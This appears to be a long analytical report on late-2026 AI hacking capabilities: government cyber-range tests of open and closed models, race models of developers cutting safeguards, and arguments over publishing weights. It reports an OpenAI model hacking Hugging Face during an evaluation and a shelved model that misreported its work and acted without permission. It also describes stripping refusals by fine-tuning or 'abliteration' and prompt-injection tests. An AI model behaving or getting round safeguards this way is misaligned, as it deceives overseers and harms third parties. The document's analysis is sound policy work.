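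The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain the weakness. If Moonshot had trained K3 on Claude's answers, Anthropic's classifiers would have kept most advanced hacking material out of the training data drawn from them. K3 could then have done well on ordinary benchmarks without learning to write exploits. This is plausible, but nobody has shown how much K3 learned from Claude. If distillation did hold K3 back, the limit was probably temporary, because exploit skill can also come from a developer's own training material, as happened with K3.1 Pro.

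### Kimi K3.1 Pro caught up with Mythos 5 on network attacks

Constantin reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained on filtered data, came out on October 23, a little over three months after K3. On December 8, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared it with Mythos 5, Anthropic's restricted model from June, on three new ranges. Both models had the same hacking tools and no internet access. AISI ran Mythos 5 with its safeguards disabled and K3.1 Pro as Moonshot had released it.

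*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes the ranges. Doing Life is a small company network with basic protections that The Last Ones lacked, including antivirus software on every machine. The model starts inside the network and has to complete 23 steps. In the advanced version, the model starts outside with no passwords and has to get in through a vulnerable website, and the machines behind that website have up-to-date fixes. Zero Energy is the hardest of the three. AISI planted no route through it, and a security review had left no known way in.

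| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doing Life | 3 of 10 completed, step 20 on average | 2 of 10 completed, step 19 on average |
| Doing Life Advanced | 1 of 10 completed | None completed, step 21 of 23 at best |
| Zero Energy | 0 of 12 completed | 0 of 12 completed |

K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and AISI didn't need to jailbreak or modify it. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reported that each successful attack cost about $42 to run and that AISI gave no equivalent figure for Mythos 5. The $42 seems to exclude failed attempts. If those cost about the same, an attacker would pay around $140 per success on Doing Life and $420 on the advanced version, which is still very little for work of this kind. Exploits can cost more. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) found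 that GLM-5.3 could build working Firefox exploits for roughly $1,000 each.

The difference between three successes and two is too small to rank the models. With ten attempts, 3 successes are compatible with a true success rate of about 7 to 65 percent, and 2 successes with a rate of about 3 to 56 percent (both are 95 percent confidence intervals), so one model could be considerably better than the other. The average number of steps is better evidence that they are close, because it also uses the failed runs. The failures on Zero Energy don't rule out occasional success. A model that could complete the range one time in ten would still fail 12 times in a row more than a quarter of the time.

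The ranges also had no people defending them, so nobody responded to the attack, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. Both versions of Doing Life contained a planted route, and none of the networks included cloud services. Martin quotes AISI's caution that neither version necessarily shows that a model could break into a well-defended network.

The lack of defenders in AISI's tests could also distort the comparison between the models. Two models might get equally far in an unmonitored network even if one sets off many more alarms. A real security team would probably catch that model sooner, but AISI's completion rates would not show the difference.

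AISI concluded that the lag had broadly held since July. Mythos 5 came out on June 9, about four and a half months before K3.1 Pro and almost five months before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in November. The November date better marks when Moonshot lost control of how people use the model.

Using Mythos 5 as the match may understate the lag, however. Epoch AI described Mythos 5 as only a modest improvement on Mythos Preview in cyber benchmarks. If Mythos Preview would have done about as well on the new ranges, the earliest match is from April 7 and the lag to open weights is almost seven months. The lag would be longer still if it included the weeks when Anthropic's staff were already using an early version.

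Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in early November, making a model that probably matches Mythos Preview on network attacks available to everyone. This was at the very start of the period Cheng and colleagues had forecast. But this time AISI didn't test exploit development, which was K3's weakest skill and a large part of Anthropic's reason for withholding Mythos Preview. Moonshot's own exploit test doesn't show whether K3.1 Pro has caught up on that skill.

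### OpenAI's newest models and the forecast for 2027

A week before AISI published its Kimi results, its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had completed the range on which K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 both failed. Both Astra models succeeded in every run that AISI completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. This result is more impressive than Mythos Preview's in April because the models had to find routes that AISI hadn't built into the network, which had stronger security controls than The Last Ones.

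*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports a record of 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. A difference of 12 to 0, unlike one of 3 to 2, can't plausibly be luck. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing. It also notes that a setup error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching.

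AISI had disabled the OpenAI models' cyber safeguards, so a member of the public using either model could not expect the same results. Users of a future open-weight model with the same ability would not need special access. In an assessment cited by AISI and reported by Martin, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber defense agency, says open-weight models are likely to match today's best closed models during 2027.

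The measured lags give a similar date. GPT-6 Astra was on Mantell and Stewart's list of scores on October 23. Adding four to seven months gives late February to late May 2027, or somewhat earlier if the model came out before the list. This assumes that open-weight developers will keep catching up at the same speed after another large jump. K3.1 Pro offers some support for that assumption on network attacks, but it is a single model, and Zero Energy was the one range where it never completed the attack.

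## Why a developer in a race gains by cutting safeguards

A developer that releases a hacking-capable model with fewer protections keeps most of the benefit. It can start charging customers sooner, because it doesn't wait for classifiers to pass their tests, and it annoys fewer customers because the model refuses harmless requests less often. Most of the harm falls on other people, which economists call an externality. If a criminal uses the model to break into a hospital, the hospital and its patients suffer nearly all of the harm.

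Experts on AI risk see a similar mismatch. Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 of them in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The experts held AI developers and governing bodies most responsible for dealing with the risks, and thought users and the general public were most exposed. They also ranked competition between developers among the five most severe of 24 risks, with a 16.6 percent chance of catastrophic harm within five years. That figure is an average of opinions, so it is better evidence of how worried experts are than of how often races end badly.

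A developer that ignored harm to third parties would safeguard its model too little even if it had no rivals. Competition adds a separate problem, because a developer with strict safeguards can lose business to one without them.

### A release game with invented numbers

Suppose developers A and B have equally capable models, and each must choose whether to release with full safeguards or cut them. The payoffs below are hypothetical and represent each company's overall gain, excluding harm to the public.

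| | B keeps full safeguards | B cuts safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A keeps full safeguards | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 3, B gets 8 |
| A cuts safeguards | A gets 8, B gets 3 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

If company B keeps its safeguards, company A gets 6 by keeping its own and 8 by cutting them. If B cuts, A gets 3 by keeping and 4 by cutting. A does better by cutting in both cases, and B faces the same numbers. Both therefore cut and get 4 each, although they would have got 6 each if both had kept their safeguards. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and neither company has to be reckless or wrong about the danger to end up in it.

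With a penalty of 3 for cutting safeguards, a developer that cuts gets 5 if its rival keeps full safeguards and 1 if its rival cuts too. A developer that keeps its safeguards gets 6 and 3 in the same two cases, so both developers keep them and neither incurs the penalty. Any penalty above 2 would have this effect, because 2 is the most a developer can gain by cutting without the penalty. With a penalty between 1 and 2, a developer would gain by cutting only if its rival didn't cut, so one would probably cut and the other wouldn't.

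The penalty works poorly if it applies only to A, perhaps because B is in another country. A keeps its safeguards, B still gains by cutting its own, and A ends up with 3 and B with 8. A is worse off than it was without the penalty, when it got 4. The public gains little, because an attacker can use B's equally capable model.

Another assumption behind the payoffs is that the developers themselves would prefer everyone keeping safeguards to everyone cutting them. If each got 7 when both cut, both would still cut, but neither would have a commercial reason to want a common rule. The only reason for a rule would then be to prevent harm to other people.

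Real developers release models repeatedly, so each can respond to a rival's cuts in later rounds. Suppose each keeps full safeguards until its rival cuts, and then cuts forever. A developer that cuts first gains 2 in that round and loses 2 in every later round, so it benefits only if it values each round less than half as much as the one before. If the rival takes two rounds to notice, the developer gains 2 twice, and restraint holds only if developers value each round at least 71 percent as much as the one before. Without an outside penalty, restraint therefore depends on developers being patient and noticing cuts quickly.

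### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how far teams would cut safety in a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a weaker team can beat a stronger one by taking more risk. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

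A team gets a utility of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after any disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When the parameter μ is large, capability mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by cutting safety.

In the simplest case no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same *s* and have the same chance of winning, 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. But it might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added ε to the chance of disaster. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

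se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. When μ and *e* are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, which gives a 50 percent chance of disaster, while five teams each choose one fifth, which gives an 80 percent chance. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by adding risk.

The calculation changes when teams know more. If each knows its own capability, the weaker ones take the bigger risks. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team always wins and sets its safety by the size of its lead over second place. It chooses *s* equal to the lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1, which is just enough risk to stop the runner-up from trying to overtake. The formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 1:

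| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More enmity between teams always raises the risk, and teams are safest when they know nothing about any team's capability, including their own. More teams usually raise the risk too, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. For example, with μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to 1.3 percent, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom wins against a large field.

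Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) found in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that revealing rivals' capabilities can raise or lower risk, partly because states compete less when they learn that their capabilities are far apart.

Armstrong and colleagues were not writing about software releases, and several of their assumptions do not fit that case well. They assume a single winner, but several AI developers sell comparable models at the same time and second place is still worth a lot, so the real pressure to cut safeguards is probably weaker than in their race. They also assume that a disaster wipes out the winner's payoff, which gives the winner a strong reason to be careful. A wave of computer break-ins would leave most AI developers in business, so their real incentive to be careful is weaker.

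The assumption that only the winner's safety matters fits hacking worst, because attackers could just as well use a less protected model from the developer in third place.

Safety also doesn't simply reduce speed. Anthropic delayed its public Mythos-class release to build classifiers, but a developer can reuse much of that work on its next model. After that, safeguards hurt the developer mainly when customers leave because of refusals. In the modeled race, each team also chooses its level of safety only once. This is realistic for a developer that publishes its weights, but the developer of a closed model can tighten the filters later.

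### When rivals might hold back

Several economists published newer race models in 2026, mostly about how fast companies develop AI and the danger of losing control of it. Their results therefore apply only partly to safeguards against misuse, but they help show whether one company's restraint affects its rivals.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual work. In the model, the more firms are racing, the larger the share each spends on speed. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that a catastrophe would hit a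 firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

The same researchers are more hopeful about commitments, because if one firm can convincingly commit to going slower, its rivals should slow down too. This can't happen in the invented release game, where B gains by cutting safeguards no matter what A does. Which account is right depends on whether one firm's restraint makes cutting safeguards less attractive to its rivals or leaves them more customers to win.

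Gan (2026) concludes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that when one lab slows down alone, the others slow only part of the way, so slowing alone achieves much less than a rule that applies to every lab. In an illustrative case with three labs, racing has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, and a common rule lowers that chance to 4.1 percent. The 75 percent is an assumption taken from a published scenario, so the comparison matters more than either number.

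Gan also finds that labs would slow to the coordinated pace if all of them published their findings immediately, because no lab could get ahead and each would face all of the danger its own research created. This finding doesn't support publishing the weights of hacking-capable models. The danger Gan considers is loss of control, and publication doesn't increase it the way handing an attacker a better tool increases hacking. Gan adds that real releases come late and that labs keep some research private.

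The most detailed treatment of voluntary restraint is by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Two firms can change their speed at any moment while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits. The outcome depends on the size of this risk compared with two cutoffs:

lower cutoff = (1 − g)(α − β), upper cutoff = (1 − g)α

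Here α is how strongly a firm's profits grow with its own capability, β is how strongly they shrink as its rival's capability grows, and *g* is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Below the lower cutoff, the firms can't sustain restraint. Between the two cutoffs, both racing and mutual restraint are stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects its rival to do. Above the upper cutoff, restraint is stable but always racing isn't. In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is one half, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1.

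Only the risk to the firms themselves counts here. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if firms also considered losses to society. Hacking by strangers harms a developer much less than a disaster that ends its business, so the risk to the developer from releasing a hacking-capable model is probably towards the low end, where racing is the only stable outcome.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. If a firm can hide its internal models for a while, it can build a lead before its rival responds, and the longer the delay, the more tempting this becomes. Between the cutoffs, restraint can last only if the delay is below some limit. Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance was safest, but the teams in their model choose only once, so they can use information only to decide how hard to push. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can react to what they see. This is closer to the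 situation of AI developers, who release models repeatedly, at least for information about whether a rival has cut its safeguards.

### An experiment on falling behind

There is little direct evidence on how people behave in such a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Fernández Domingos and Han paired people recruited online to play rival technology companies. Their main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs.

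In each round, each player chose a safe move, which advanced them 1 step, or an unsafe move, which advanced them 1.5. Unsafe moves also earned more points right away. Two safe players earned 1 point each and two unsafe players earned 2 each, while in a mixed pair the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. After five rounds, each further round had a 20 percent chance of ending the race. The player ahead at the end won a prize of 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split it.

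A player who won or tied the race could suffer a setback and lose all their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of that player's moves that had been unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Players who lost the race faced no such risk.

Under these rules, a player gains by taking at least a little risk. If two players always choose safe in a nine-round race, each earns 59 points. If one of them makes a single unsafe move, that player wins outright. Even in the 90 percent group, that move carries only a 10 percent chance of a setback and raises the player's expected payoff to about 99 points.

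Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data, and both failed. They expected fewer unsafe moves when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but unsafe moves averaged 56.4 percent at the higher risk and 55.8 percent at the lower. They also expected people's general attitude to risk, measured in a separate gambling task, to predict their choices, but it didn't.

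The researchers added the 10 percent group later, after seeing that players weren't behaving as predicted. Its players made unsafe moves 64 percent of the time. It's hard to say how much of the difference from the 60 percent group comes from the lower risk. The 10 percent group played at a different time, and 67 of its 97 members were South African, compared with 24 of 105 in the 60 percent group. The difference was no longer statistically significant in regressions that controlled for demographics and risk attitudes.

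The results about rivalry are exploratory, because the researchers looked for these patterns after the planned tests had failed. In a logistic regression, a player's odds of choosing unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if a rival had made an unsafe move in the previous round (a log-odds coefficient of 0.863). A player with a 50 percent chance of choosing unsafe would move to about 70 percent.

That estimate fell to between 0.607 and 0.640 (a multiplier of 1.8 to 1.9) when the regression allowed the effect to vary with the player's own last move and position in the race. These figures apply to a player who had just moved safely and was in an average position. In a model that the researchers had specified in advance and that gives each pair its own baseline, the coefficient was 0.282 (a multiplier of 1.3, p = 0.057). Part of the larger estimate may therefore reflect pairs in which both players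 were unsafe throughout, without either reacting to the other.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both players had moved safely, each step a player was ahead lowered the odds of an unsafe move by about 26 percent (coefficient −0.296). This effect was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it wasn't significant when the regression left out the player's first move. After the player had moved unsafely and the rival safely, each step ahead instead raised the odds by about 19 percent. Players who like unsafe moves get ahead by making them, which could hide a real fear of falling behind.

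The experiment offers some support for one mechanism that may apply to companies, which is that people in a race tend to match a rival's risky move. It also suggests that this tendency need not depend on liking risk. It doesn't show how strong the tendency is at a company with lawyers, a board and billions of dollars at stake. It also leaves out the central feature of the release problem, harm to others, because an unsafe player's setback hurt nobody else. And every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show that people would have played more safely without one.

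Tests of AI systems playing the same game don't fill these gaps. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, tested seven systems and found that they behaved very differently. In races with three to five players, unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of competitors. The systems could recall the rules well and still lose track of the race, so their moves may be weak evidence about strategy.

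### Customers, liability, reputation and a large lead

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) warns that competition can push a company's investment in safety below the level it would choose if it were certain of being first. The paper accepts much of the case against a race to the bottom, which is that unsafe products are bad for business. Safer systems tend to be worth more to buyers and to cause fewer accidents for which the company has to pay, so a company certain of being first would invest in safety as far as markets, courts and regulators rewarded it.

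In the invented game, a reward of more than 2 for keeping full safeguards would work as well as a penalty of more than 2 for cutting them. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether the combined rewards for safety exceed what a developer gains by cutting safeguards.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, makes a good case that customers can help counter the pressure to cut safeguards. In the paper's setup, one company supplies an AI model to competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice, the agency suffers, so it will pay for a safer one. Competition between the agencies generally makes them spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit, the opposite of a race to the bottom. But the company supplying the model may still invest too little, because it has to bargain over fees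 and receives only part of the value its safety work creates.

However, these customers pay to avoid accidents that hurt them. A travel agency gains nothing when its supplier stops a stranger from writing a browser exploit, and a security firm may prefer a supplier that refuses less. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks. Customer demand is therefore a good reason to expect reliable models, but a much weaker reason to expect models that are hard to misuse.

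Liability could cover harm to strangers, and in Tsoy's model higher fines for accidents do increase investment in safety. But a hacking victim would have to find out which model the attacker used, and only a closed developer is likely to have records of this. Liability might then fall mainly on the developers that monitor their users, which would resemble the penalty that applied only to A.

The difficulty of tracing harm to its source also weakens reputation as an incentive to keep safeguards. A careful company benefits less from its reputation because a serious incident could damage trust in every AI developer, including those that had kept strong safeguards.

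A large lead is a more promising reason for caution. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, a team that knows it is far enough ahead takes every precaution, because nobody can catch it by cutting corners. Fudenberg and Koh find that a leader may stop and wait for its rival, provided that safety research isn't too far behind. A weak follower may hold back as well. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a study of states, finds that a follower that isn't very capable avoids a risky technology unless it catches up.

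AI developers have not had leads like that for long. OpenAI came close to Mythos Preview within weeks, and open-weight models have followed within months. Followers also have customers for models well short of the best, so they don't need to catch up before they release. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the follower keeps going at full speed until the two are level, so a leader that pauses uses up part of the lead that allowed it to be careful.

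## Commercial, political and principled reasons for actual release decisions

Models of an AI race explain why a developer might cut safeguards, but not why Z.ai or OpenAI released a particular model when it did. Companies give the reasons that suit them, and some of the most likely motives leave no written record.

Z.ai and Moonshot chose to publish their models' weights, and as a consequence lost the classifiers, monitoring and account bans of a hosted service. Either company could have made that choice without wanting weak safeguards, because it found the reasons to publish stronger than the reasons not to.

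### What Z.ai and Moonshot gain from open weights

Z.ai's finances are unusually well documented because it is publicly traded. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded the company in 2019. CAISI reports that Z.ai's revenue was $105 million in 2025 and has doubled every year since 2022. On January 8, 2026, the company became the first major Chinese AI developer to go public, listing in Hong Kong at a market value of $7 billion. By July 17 it was worth $65 billion.

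The July valuation is about 620 times Z.ai's 2025 revenue, up from 67 times at the listing. If revenue kept doubling every year, it would not reach even a tenth of that valuation until 2031. Shareholders paying that price expect enormous growth, and Z.ai was also planning a second listing in Shanghai to raise more money. A model that looks close to the frontier helps with both. But this is an inference about incentives. The figures don't show that any investor pushed Z.ai to publish GLM-5.2, and investors might have preferred a closed model, which is easier to charge for.

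The usual commercial reason for giving a model away is to win users and outside developers. Programmers build tools around a model they can download, other companies host it, and some of the people who try it later pay the original developer. Moonshot AI wants both this reach and the income from a closed model. In October it released Kimi K3.1 Pro and a faster version on its own apps and paid programming service, and promised the weights by November 4. That made it the only seller for about 12 days. In the podcast episode *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (Lambert, 2026), the AI evaluator Florian Brand says such exclusive periods are becoming more common. A year earlier, developers often published weights before the standard software could run them properly.

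The exclusive period could also help safety. While Moonshot is the only host, it can still add filters or delay publication if testers find something alarming. Extending the period from two weeks to three months would give testers more time but make the model less attractive to the outside developers Moonshot wants.

Publishing a model's weights helps keep its price low, which is part of its appeal. Anyone with enough chips can sell access to the same model, so the original developer can't charge much more than other sellers do. This probably leaves less money for monitoring and account checks, even on the developer's own service.

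Limited computing power is another plausible motive. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites figures that put the US share of the world's AI supercomputer performance at about three quarters and China's at about 15 percent. A company that can't get enough chips to serve customers worldwide can release its model's weights so they can run it on their own. I think this is a reasonable guess about Z.ai and Moonshot, but it isn't an established reason for either release.

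State policy is harder to assess. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that China understands how attractive cheap, adaptable models are to poorer countries, and that the United States will lose influence if it doesn't compete. A Chinese company could benefit from state policy without instructions on any particular model. China's draft export rules also favor openness because they would exempt technology that is already public, but China proposed them in October, too late to explain the release of GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3.

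American policy also gave foreign customers a reason to want open weights. When the June order led Anthropic to cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the security newsletter Resilient Cyber argued that every US ally now had a concrete reason to wonder whether American AI was politically risky to build on. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 four days after the order. That was probably too soon for the order to have caused the release, but the timing favored Z.ai.

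CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 give some evidence of which protections Z.ai considered worth building or advertising. Z.ai published coding results for the model, but CAISI found no results from the company on hacking ability, safeguards or resistance to hijacking. In a hijacking attack, someone hides instructions in an email or document so that the model works against its own user. GLM-5.2 resisted all 31 publicly known hijacking attacks that CAISI tried, although the US closed models CAISI tested held up better against attacks tailored to them. GLM-5.2 never refused to build an exploit in CAISI's tests.

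The results fit the idea that customers will pay for protection against harm to themselves but not to others, since hijacking hurts the customer and an exploit usually hurts a stranger. But the results come from a single model, and GLM-5.2 refused most requests that stated a malicious purpose, so Z.ai hadn't ignored harm to strangers altogether. Moonshot also spent effort filtering hacking material out of K3.1 Pro's training, which is hard to explain if it cared only about winning users.

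### The principled case for publishing weights

Many people who support open weights have no model to sell. In *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* (Lambert and Xu, 2026), Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, and the writer Kevin Xu describe open source as a way of building and sharing technology in public. They consider it safe, secure and good for economic growth, and in June they feared that the US government might ban it, perhaps by accident.

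Privacy is the most straightforward benefit, because someone who runs a model on their own computers doesn't have to send their data to anyone. A law firm that can't accept Anthropic's 30-day retention of traffic on Mythos-class models could use a downloaded model instead.

Open models let researchers repeat each other's experiments on an unchanged copy and look inside the model. The Stimson Center compares them to open-source software, where many outsiders can spot bugs that one company's staff would miss. The comparison is only partly right, because nobody can read a model's weights the way a programmer reads source code, and a developer that learns of a dangerous flaw can't fix the copies people already have.

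Supporters also argue that open weights make society more resilient, because no government or company can switch off a downloaded model. Fable 5, by contrast, was switched off for its users in June. Stimson's main concern is how society prepares for attacks. It expects models like Mythos to spread whatever the leading companies do, so it wants money and attention to go into fixing software faster. It notes that the Trump administration had proposed cutting $700 million from the US cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget.

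This is a good argument for spending more on defense, but a weaker one against restricting models, because a delay gives defenders time to use the money. Stimson accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, but objects to restriction as a long-term solution.

Defenders' access is a stronger argument for open release. By June, Project Glasswing had grown to about 200 organizations, but a small hospital, a volunteer who maintains a widely used program or an independent researcher may need the same help. All of them can use an open model without applying. So can attackers, and the benefit therefore depends on whether defenders can make better use of it than attackers can.

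The argument about power concerns who gets to decide. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites a study that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which had the chips used for AI. China and the United States together had 49 of the regions with these chips, and the rest of the world had 52. A country without these chips can't train its own advanced model, but it can download a smaller one that runs on ordinary servers and adapt it to local languages and laws.

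However, this argument applies best to small models, and the greatest hacking risk comes from large ones. Moonshot describes K3.1 Pro as a model in the 3-trillion-parameter class. Even at half a byte per parameter, its weights would take about 1.5 terabytes, far more than an ordinary server can hold in memory. A developer could therefore serve many of the users Gomes has in mind by publishing smaller models and keeping its largest one closed. This would not satisfy a country that has the chips to run the best model and wants to use it free of foreign control.

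Gomes also argues that restrictions can push people toward tools that nobody supervises. One piece of evidence is a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69 percent of organizations suspected or had evidence that staff were using forbidden public AI tools. The survey shows that people get around workplace rules when a tool is useful, but it is weak evidence about criminals, who avoid supervision anyway.

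A more technical objection is that closed models can lose their safeguards too. Gomes cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues undermined the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's own customization service, at a cost of less than $0.20. A policy that restricts only downloads would not prevent this. But OpenAI can screen the examples customers submit or close the service, while Z.ai has no such control over someone retraining GLM-5.2 at home. Gomes accepts that the benefits of open weights are inseparable from their risks, and proposes controls on the chips that run the models.

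### How Lambert reconsidered the risk

Lambert had been unsure about a Mythos-level open model since April. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he opposed the general alarm about open-weight models but thought this case was more complicated than earlier scares, because the danger to computer systems was less hypothetical than risks such as the biological ones people had feared from GPT-4.

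By early autumn he was more confident. He wrote that if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Mythos in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected more security incidents, but thought they would be an existing problem speeding up. His main evidence was Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which he thought had matched Mythos. More than a month after Z.ai published the model's weights, he saw little public sign that much had changed.

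A rush of serious vulnerability disclosures followed, which some people called "Black October". It included flaws in the web programming language PHP and the code-hosting platform GitLab. Lambert returned to his claim on October 30 in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). He still largely stood by it but was nervous, and he stressed that he was not a security expert. He thought "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive, forced change in how the whole industry maintains software, and said he should have given more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted instability in reasonable terms.

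Lambert didn't withdraw his criticism of the more dramatic warnings, such as the podcaster Rob Wiblin's statement in April that Mythos in criminal hands would be "an actual disaster". Lambert also argued that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from a Firefox user's computer, but an attacker would still have to get people to visit it. He took reports of overworked emergency security teams as a sign that the system was working.

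His concession seems right, and his original test was weaker than he made it sound. A month is a short time to learn of attacks, since victims may not notice them or may keep quiet. GLM-5.3 also came out months after April, by which time Glasswing's members had already had time to find and fix flaws. The calm after its release may be partly due to the restriction, so it doesn't show that publishing Mythos in April would have been harmless.

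What happened in October does not clearly support the other side either, because a surge of disclosures can come from defenders with closed models as well as attackers with open ones. To learn what open weights added, investigators would need to know which models people used to find the flaws and carry out the attacks.

### Judging the added risk to be small

Some people think publishing another capable model changes little because its capabilities are already available elsewhere. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) agrees with the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) that governments can no longer confine these capabilities to well-meaning users. Moonshot has used a milder version of this argument. Lawfare quotes the company as saying that Kimi K3 "still trails the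 most powerful proprietary models", and Moonshot compared K3.1 Pro with closed models in a similar way.

A developer can sincerely believe this and still be wrong about the marginal risk. Uren wrote in June, when GLM-5.2 had just appeared and was well behind Mythos Preview at building exploits. The next open model could still add a lot of risk. The argument also becomes self-fulfilling if every developer relies on it, because each release makes the next one seem harmless.

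Other developers judge that strict safeguards hinder honest security work too much. OpenAI decided this in April, when it relaxed refusals for verified defenders. But it kept identity checks, which an open-weight developer can't impose on downloaded copies.

There is also a market for "abliterated" models, which have been modified to remove their refusals. Lambert and Brand's podcast page links to two services that sell access to them, Abliteration.ai and Morph. Some of their customers are probably security researchers frustrated by refusals from other models. Because these companies sell the lack of refusals as a feature, they have a much clearer commercial motive for weak safeguards than any known for Z.ai or Moonshot.

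### OpenAI drops GPT-6.1 Astra

Closed developers also have commercial reasons to release quickly. Lambert (2026) writes in *Lessons from the hacks* that AI companies have to keep growing to keep building larger systems in an extremely competitive market. OpenAI nevertheless slowed down several times in 2026.

In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced that the company was strengthening security and monitoring for two reasons. During an evaluation, an OpenAI model had hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. OpenAI also had early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach "Critical", a level of hacking ability defined in its safety policy. A model at this level can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

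On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached this level, the first from OpenAI to do so. OpenAI responded by preparing stronger safeguards for the model's release.

Four weeks later, OpenAI abandoned the release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had planned to launch it in October. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to go ahead without permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

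Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports Jain's explanation that OpenAI wanted development to be safe inside the company as well as in the products it sold. Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* describes the decision to shelve the model as a delay and as part of a wider effort by OpenAI to slow down. According to Zeff, however, OpenAI planned to work on the safety of later, more capable models instead of returning to this one.

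OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for the next Astra model on November 17, seven weeks after the cancellation. The card has a separate section on one kind of deception. Customers waited at most about seven weeks longer for a new model than they would have under the planned October launch.

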